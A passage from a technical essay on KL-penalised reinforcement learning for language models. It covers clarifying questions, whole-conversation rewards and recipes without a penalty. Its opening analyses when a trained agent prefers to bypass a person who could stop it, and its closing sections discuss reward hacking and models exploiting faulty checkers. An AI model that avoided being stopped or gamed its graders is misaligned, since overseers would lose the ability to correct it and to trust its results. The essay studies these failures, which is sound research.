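which can exceed the value of choosing without the message if m changes the agent's estimate of the reward R. With a single fixed reward r, the inner expectation is r(a) for every message, so learning about the reward is worth nothing. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because β ln Z, the best penalized score, depends only on r, π0 and β.

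Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. A formal value learner that trusts the person to stop the action only when it is bad values waiting at 9 and acting at 8. An agent whose reward model scores the action at exactly 8 may know that people stop the action one time in ten, but it has no reason to think the action is worse on those occasions. It therefore values waiting at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and prefers to act.

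The penalty can still restrain this agent if the reference policy usually waits. If the reference policy bypasses the person 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy under the penalty bypasses them 0.2% of the time at β = 1 but 75% of the time at β = 0.1. Whether a trained model accepts being stopped therefore depends on how the reference policy behaves, which behaviour is rewarded and how large β is.

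Questions follow the same rule as other responses. Suppose the reference policy asks a clarifying question 10% of the time and guesses otherwise. If the reward model scores questions and guesses equally, the share of questions stays at 10%, just as the share of insecure programs stayed the same. If it scores questions one point lower than guesses, their share falls to 3.9% at β = 1 and 1.5% at β = 0.5. Questions would be as common as guesses at β = 1 only if the reward model scored them 2.2 points higher.

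A single fixed reward can make asking questions worthwhile if it scores the whole conversation by whether this particular user got what they wanted. The user's goal is then an unknown fact about the situation, like the contents of an unopened file, and a question can reveal it. Laidlaw and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that an assistance game with a fixed model of the human is a problem of this kind. The obstacle is therefore scoring each response on its own, before anyone knows whether it helped, rather than having only one reward function.

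### How often language models ask

Early evidence supported this. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations from emotional support, English lessons and fundraising, and had GPT-3.5 write the supporter's, teacher's or fundraiser's next turn at each point. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments, which help people check that they understand each other, and found 77.5% fewer in GPT-3.5's turns than in the human originals. Clarifying questions made up 3.8% of the teachers' turns and 0.6% of the model's, and the model never asked one in the other two settings.

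The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages. Training it to imitate good answers had no clear effect on whether it asked questions or gave acknowledgments at the points where people had. Training it on preferences made its timing steadily worse. Its follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16%, while clarifying questions stayed below 1%. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

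That looks like a small difference, but optimization can magnify it. If the questions alone caused it, the Bradley-Terry score for an answer with a question would be at least 0.29 points lower. At β = 0.1, the best penalized policy would then cut the odds of such an answer to about an eighteenth of what they were. (Answers with questions may also have had other faults, so this is only an illustration.)

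Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of real conversations with chatbots in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. They report that models are three times less likely than people to clarify, but those people were the chatbots' users. When people played the assistant in a separate data set, with different tasks, they clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. A better sign of trouble is that users reworded or corrected their requests in about 23% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant. The chatbots also gave much more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long answer that covers several interpretations can substitute for a question, but it gives the user more to read.

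Newer models differ widely in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on office tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice, and notes that a request can be ambiguous from one user and clear from another.

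When agents ask matters more than how often they ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made 48 tasks vague or incomplete in different ways and tested five models on them in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points. When the limits on what the agent could do were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected those limits fell by 73. An agent may be unable to continue without a clear goal, but it can finish a task while breaking a restriction it doesn't know about.

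No one answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues used runs of the same task with full instructions to estimate how much an answer would have helped. They found that answers to the questions agents already ask could help them finish incomplete work but would not prevent most violations. Agents therefore seem to ask mainly when they are stuck, and much less when they could go ahead and do something the user doesn't want, which is the case the off-switch game is about. The rate of asking also varied more between harnesses than between models, so a model's training only partly explains how often an agent asks.

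### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward to measure how well the conversation goes after a response. For each candidate response, another language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average score of these continuations, based on how well they meet the goal and how engaging they are, with a deduction for length.

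In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested, while another asks what the user needs. The code scores higher on immediate helpfulness, but the question scores much higher when two or three simulated turns are included, because the user's answer leads to correct code.

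Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model instructed to ask questions.

| Model | Similarity to the goal document | Code that passes its tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Instructed to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on whole conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

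They also tested the coding-trained version on questions about a passage, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, but some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

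*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for the information its answer provides. That reward alone produced useful questions, but few of them. A separate bonus for asking about ambiguous requests made questions more common but less useful, and the method needed both rewards to work well.

Its simulated user knows the true intent and answers accurately, like the person in the off-switch game who never errs. A policy trained with such a user may learn to rely too heavily on answers, because real users misread questions, lose patience or don't yet know what they want. This kind of training therefore needs a realistic model of the person, as a formal value learner does.

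### Assistants that predict the user's goal

In Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building game, the assistant keeps an explicit estimate of what the person wants. A neural network predicts, for every position in the game world, the probability that the finished house will have each type of block there. It also predicts the person's next moves. A search procedure uses both predictions to compare possible actions by looking ahead, as a chess program does.

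Separating prediction from action made a large difference. PPO, which had to learn both from the reward alone, mostly learned to do very little, because early guesses about where to put blocks were usually wrong and lowered the reward. Even with extra help, the PPO assistant built only 7% of the house, compared with 27% for the new method. The search helped mainly during training, since the trained network did equally well without it.

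The assistant also needed a rationality model, so the researchers compared several with recordings of five real players.

| Model of the human | Error in predicting real players' moves | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Boltzmann reward maximizer (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximizer with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
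| Real players | | 80% |

The reward maximizers were poor predictors and built far too fast. The imitator predicted individual moves well, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The best compromise searches for high-reward moves while staying close to the imitator. This is much like the penalized objective, except that the resulting policy is a model of the human whom the assistant learns to help. A formal value learner can therefore include a reference policy in its rationality model.

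Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two simpler ones that resemble stages of language-model training. One predicted what the player would do next and acted when it was confident, and the other also learned to imitate an expert helper. The simulated human needed 245 building actions when working alone, 240 and 241 with the simpler assistants, and 179 with the new one. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant couldn't ask questions in words, but it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

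These results show that an agent can act usefully even when the number of possible goals is enormous. The researchers didn't compare the method with training from human feedback, because they thought people would find it hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, so the results don't show which works better.

They also sketch a version for language models. Designers would write many task descriptions, have one language model play a user with one of those tasks, and have another judge the finished conversation. CollabLLM already has most of these parts, but it doesn't keep an explicit estimate of the goal.

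A language model can provide such an estimate by judging how likely the user's words are under each possible goal. Suppose someone writes "clean up this folder" and might want the drafts deleted or sorted. If the model assigns those words twice the probability when the user wants sorting, even odds become two to one in favour of sorting. Let the right choice be worth 1, mistaken sorting 0 and mistaken deletion −5. Sorting is then worth 0.67 on average and deleting −3, while asking first is worth 1 minus a penalty for the interruption. The assistant should ask if that penalty is less than 0.33.

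Listing the possible goals is difficult. Laidlaw and colleagues count a 2024 system by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues among the earlier, small assistance games, which have far too few possible goals for open-ended requests. If the user wanted the folder's access permissions cleaned up but that goal isn't on the list, the assistant will ask whether to sort or delete the drafts, and either answer will lead it to do the wrong thing with more confidence.

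## Training runs that drop the penalty

Since 2025, many published recipes for training reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, have left out the KL penalty. These models learn largely from verifiable rewards, where a program compares the final answer with a key or runs the model's code on tests.

### What developers have published

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

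new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The error is (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2, so β changes by at most 2% per update. If the divergence stays at twice the target, β takes about 35 updates to double. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, over continuations of only 24 tokens.

Later developers mostly went back to a small fixed β. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, compares human ratings at different values of β. Results were poor at both 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

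The best β also depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank when the reward model had 13 billion parameters. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance dropped less, and the policy reached higher performance at a smaller β. Lowering β reduced mathematics scores but raised the score on one benchmark, because that benchmark used GPT-4 as the judge and the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences.

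If a better reward model allows a smaller penalty, a reward that is always right might need none. Many developers now treat verifiable rewards as accurate enough to train without one. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert describes several 2026 recipes without a penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two from 2025.

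| Recipe | Reward | Reference policy in the objective | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, style (2019) | Learned | GPT-2, further trained on books | Adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats |
| GPT-2, summaries (2019) | Learned | GPT-2 | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit posts |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Learned | Model trained on human demonstrations | Best at 0.01 to 0.02 |
| open-instruct, a training library | Varies | Varies | 0.05 |
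| Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO (2025) | Verifiable | None | 0 |
| Magistral Medium (2025) | Verifiable | None | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo (2025) | Verifiable | None | 0 |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K3 (2026) | Tasks with tools | None | 0 |
| TMax (2026) | Tasks in a computer terminal | None | 0 |

The trend isn't uniform. *Gradient Regularization* also cites a 2025 Kimi report as keeping the penalty for stability, while Lambert says the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

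Values of β are also not directly comparable, because papers scale their rewards differently. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards once, so that scores of the reference policy's samples had a standard deviation of 1. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation within the group of sampled responses. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and about 0.1 when 1% are. A β of 0.05 then has the same effect as a β of 0.025 with the original rewards in the first case and 0.005 in the second. GRPO's penalty is therefore weaker on problems the model rarely solves than on those it solves half the time.

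The table omits OpenAI's o1, which made this kind of training famous. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an open training system, says that OpenAI's blog post on o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 both conceal key technical details. The team's first attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's result scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47%. The published recipes therefore can't show whether the leading closed models are still trained with a penalty.

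### The reasons for leaving it out

*DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a reasoning model can move very far from its starting point during training. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, observes that the policy moves far under GRPO even with the penalty. Computing the penalty also requires keeping a copy of the reference model, and Mistral could not justify the extra compute. Lambert quotes GLM-5's developers as saying they removed the penalty to speed up improvement.

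The argument that dropping the penalty saves computing resources is sound, but the argument from distance is weak. If a policy moves far from the reference despite a penalty, the penalty was too small to hold it back, and a larger one might still have been useful.

The formula for π* suggests that a penalty of the usual size hardly restricts the final policy. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, that factor is about 485 million. A model that initially solved a problem once in a million attempts would solve it 99.8% of the time at the optimum. If such a penalty does harm, it must be by slowing the training toward that optimum.

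An experiment in *Gradient Regularization* fits this explanation. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, with rewards from a rule that checked answers and formatting. The penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and the larger model's from 72.9% to 72.4%, although it had rescued the larger model when a weak language model was the judge.

This supports the third reason for dropping the penalty, that rule-based rewards are harder to exploit. *DAPO* uses a rule-based reward for that reason, and Lambert calls verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimization. If the penalty is a stopgap, a reliable checker removes the need for it.

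There is less direct evidence that removing the penalty improves results. *DAPO* breaks its improvement from 30% to 50% on AIME into five steps, such as discarding problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, but removing the penalty isn't one of them. The TMax team, which includes Lambert, measured the effect of the penalty on agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β = 0 in the final recipe.

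Mistral and the *DAPO* researchers dropped the penalty but added other corrections. In Mistral's early experiments, models trained on mathematics and code often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response, which was coherent but not what users would want. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added a reward of 0.1 for keeping the problem, reasoning and answer in the same language. The *DAPO* researchers found gibberish and repeated words in very long responses, and changed how training weights long responses to discourage these. A strong enough penalty might have prevented both faults, since ordinary text rarely contains either, but without one, engineers have to notice and correct each fault themselves.

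### Limits on each step

Recipes without a reference policy still limit how far the policy moves at once. PPO and GRPO do this by clipping, which compares each token's probability under the policy being trained with its probability under the policy that generated the current batch of responses. Once a rewarded token has become 20% more likely than it was under the earlier policy, raising its probability further doesn't improve the training objective.

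Clipping restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while the limit for a token at 90% is 108%, so it can rise all the way to 100%. Training therefore strengthens existing behavior more easily than it establishes new behavior. *DAPO* reports that responses to the same problem became nearly identical, and it raised the limit on a token's relative increase from 20% to 28% to give rare tokens more room. Mistral adjusted its limit between 26% and 28%.

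These limits apply to each batch, and each new batch starts from where the last one ended. A token whose probability starts at 1% and rises by a factor of 1.2 per batch passes 50% after 22 batches. With a limit of 28% instead of 20%, it takes 16. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used about 2,000 batches, so clipping doesn't usefully limit total drift.

Resetting the reference policy has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues introduced resets in ProRL (2025). According to *Gradient Regularization*, they wanted to keep the penalty from dominating the reward, and they reset the reference when the reward stopped rising. Because the exponential factors of successive stages multiply, ten stages at β = 0.5 allow as much change as a single stage at β = 0.05, even though each stage looks like a small change from the one before. If developers keep adding stages, the original model eventually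 stops constraining the result.

Each update relies on responses sampled from a recent policy, so it is reliable only for policies close to that one, and clipping keeps the update within that range. A fixed reference guards against a different problem, a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, which the policy can still reach through many small steps. A correct answer key is as valid for new responses as for old ones, so training with one leaves only the first problem.

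Another remedy for an outdated reward model is to collect new judgments. In some summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept asking people to compare the current policy's summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. Labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on judgments of the original model's summaries in about two out of three comparisons. Collecting new judgments moves the region where the reward is trustworthy along with the policy. It is also closer to how a formal value learner works, since that learner keeps learning as it acts. But Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to check the labelers' work quickly enough, and recommended collecting judgments in batches instead.

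According to Lambert, researchers in 2026 have shifted further towards limiting each step. Agents that use tools may take more than 20 turns to finish a task. The software that generates their responses computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains them, and it may run an older version of the policy. In TMax, training was stable below 5 turns and became increasingly unstable beyond 10. Newer methods ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating policy and the training policy. These methods keep training stable, but none compares the policy with a model of human text.

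### Staying close without being told to

A policy trained without a penalty may still end up near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement-learning runs used a reward for success and no KL penalty.

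One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, with the largest drop after training on mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. The model had to show whether each digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the same kind. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original model answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 10% and "9" 40%. The closest policy that is always right answers "4" 83% of the time and "8" 17%, with a divergence of 0.5 nats from the original. Someone writing training labels might instead choose "0" for every even digit. If the original model answers "0" once in a thousand times, always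 answering "0" has a divergence of 6.9 nats. Both policies are always correct, but the second requires a much larger change to the model.

In the digit test, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot of an older task, regardless of training method. For the language models, it explained 71%. Both figures use KL(π0 ‖ π), the opposite direction from the penalty. The penalty's direction explained 93% in the digit test, while the size of the change in the model's weights explained at most 58%.

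Reinforcement learning seems to stay close to the original model because it trains on the model's own responses. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions, and the two that trained on the model's own responses stayed closer to the original model than the two that used outside answers. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference. In the digit test, supervised fine-tuning on the closest correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so which solution the model reaches matters more than the training method.

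They also prove a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, training converges to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that always succeed. If the model can represent it, this is the starting policy with all failures removed and the remaining responses in their original proportions. As β approaches zero, the formula for π* gives the same policy. In theory, a run with no penalty and a run with a vanishingly small one therefore produce the same policy, and the starting model still acts as a prior over the successful responses.

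Real training doesn't always follow the theorem. Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a model for mentioning Paris, and it just repeated the word, although the successful policy closest to the reference would have written ordinary sentences. *DAPO* also reports a model giving nearly identical responses, although the closest successful policy would have kept the original variety among correct responses.

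*Magistral* offers some support from a larger model, which maintained or improved its ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software functions after training on text alone without a penalty. But Shenfeld and colleagues caution that they have not tested the largest models and don't know why divergence on a new task disrupts old skills. Their benchmarks also measure only whether a model keeps its abilities, and a model can keep them all while exploiting its reward.

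### A few tokens out of thousands

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of the base model at every position in the trained models' responses to AIME problems. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, which has no penalty, and at over 98% after training with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe.

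Even where the DAPO model and the base model disagreed, more than 80% of the DAPO model's most likely tokens were already among the base model's top three. Only about 5% had a probability below 1% in the base model.

Meng and colleagues then generated text with one model, swapping in the other model's tokens where the two models' predictions differed most. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

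| Model writing the response | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

So a small share of tokens accounts for nearly all of the improvement. This helps reconcile the finding that training changes little with the claim that reasoning models move very far from their starting point, because a policy can stay close to its reference at almost every token and still be very far from it over a whole response. For example, if training doubles the probability of each of 280 tokens in a response, each doubling adds 0.69 nats, and together they add 194 nats, far more than the 10 nats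 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text.

The swaps also bear on the forum argument that a KL penalty governs wording more than plans. Most of the base model's tokens that led the DAPO and SimpleRL models to wrong answers were reasonable where they appeared, and a human reader might have considered them interchangeable with the originals. They still changed the reasoning that followed. A few ordinary-looking words might likewise turn an honest plan into a dishonest one, though this is an extrapolation, since Meng and colleagues tested only mathematical problems. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that familiar-looking text always leads to familiar conclusions.

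### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

If training mainly strengthens what a base model can already do, better results don't prove the reward was right. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that training on wrong rewards raised some base models' scores.

The objective alone can't explain a gain from a reward that is unrelated to the response. If a coin toss decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, every response has an expected reward of 0.5, so the best penalized policy is the reference policy itself. Any consistent improvement has to come from the training procedure, for example because clipping favours tokens that are already common. If a model's most common approach is also its most accurate, making that approach more frequent raises its score. The improvement then depends on the starting model, but a developer who looks only at the score may credit the reward.

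A reward meant to be exact still depends on the quality of its checker. Mistral cut about 700,000 mathematics problems to 38,000, mostly to get the right level of difficulty. It also removed problems where most of a model's answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key, because the key was then more likely to be wrong. For code, it ran each program on 20 randomly chosen tests. A program that fails 5% of all possible tests would pass all 20 about 36% of the time and receive full credit.

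The data for *DAPO* have a different weakness, in that some wrong answers can earn the reward. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer is a whole number, which is easy to check. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new answer is a + b + c. The correct answer (1 + √5)/2 becomes 8, but so does the wrong answer (3 + √3)/2, so the rule would reward both.

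*Gradient Regularization* reports two problems with training on rule-based rewards without a penalty. The smaller Qwen2.5 model optimized the reward for correct formatting at the expense of accuracy. In a second experiment, on harder mathematics, a larger model improved at every level of difficulty for the first 250 steps. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest problems but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. The paper calls this a form of reward hacking. The term applies only loosely, since the model earned its reward by answering correctly, but the result shows that training on an accurate reward can still produce uneven performance.

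Models also exploit checkers, as one did with the faulty programming grader in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. Staying close to the reference policy does not help if that policy cheats as often as it does honest work. Suppose it produces a correct proof and a trick equally often, and the checker accepts both. The closest policy that always passes then gives each half the time, and only a better checker can separate them.
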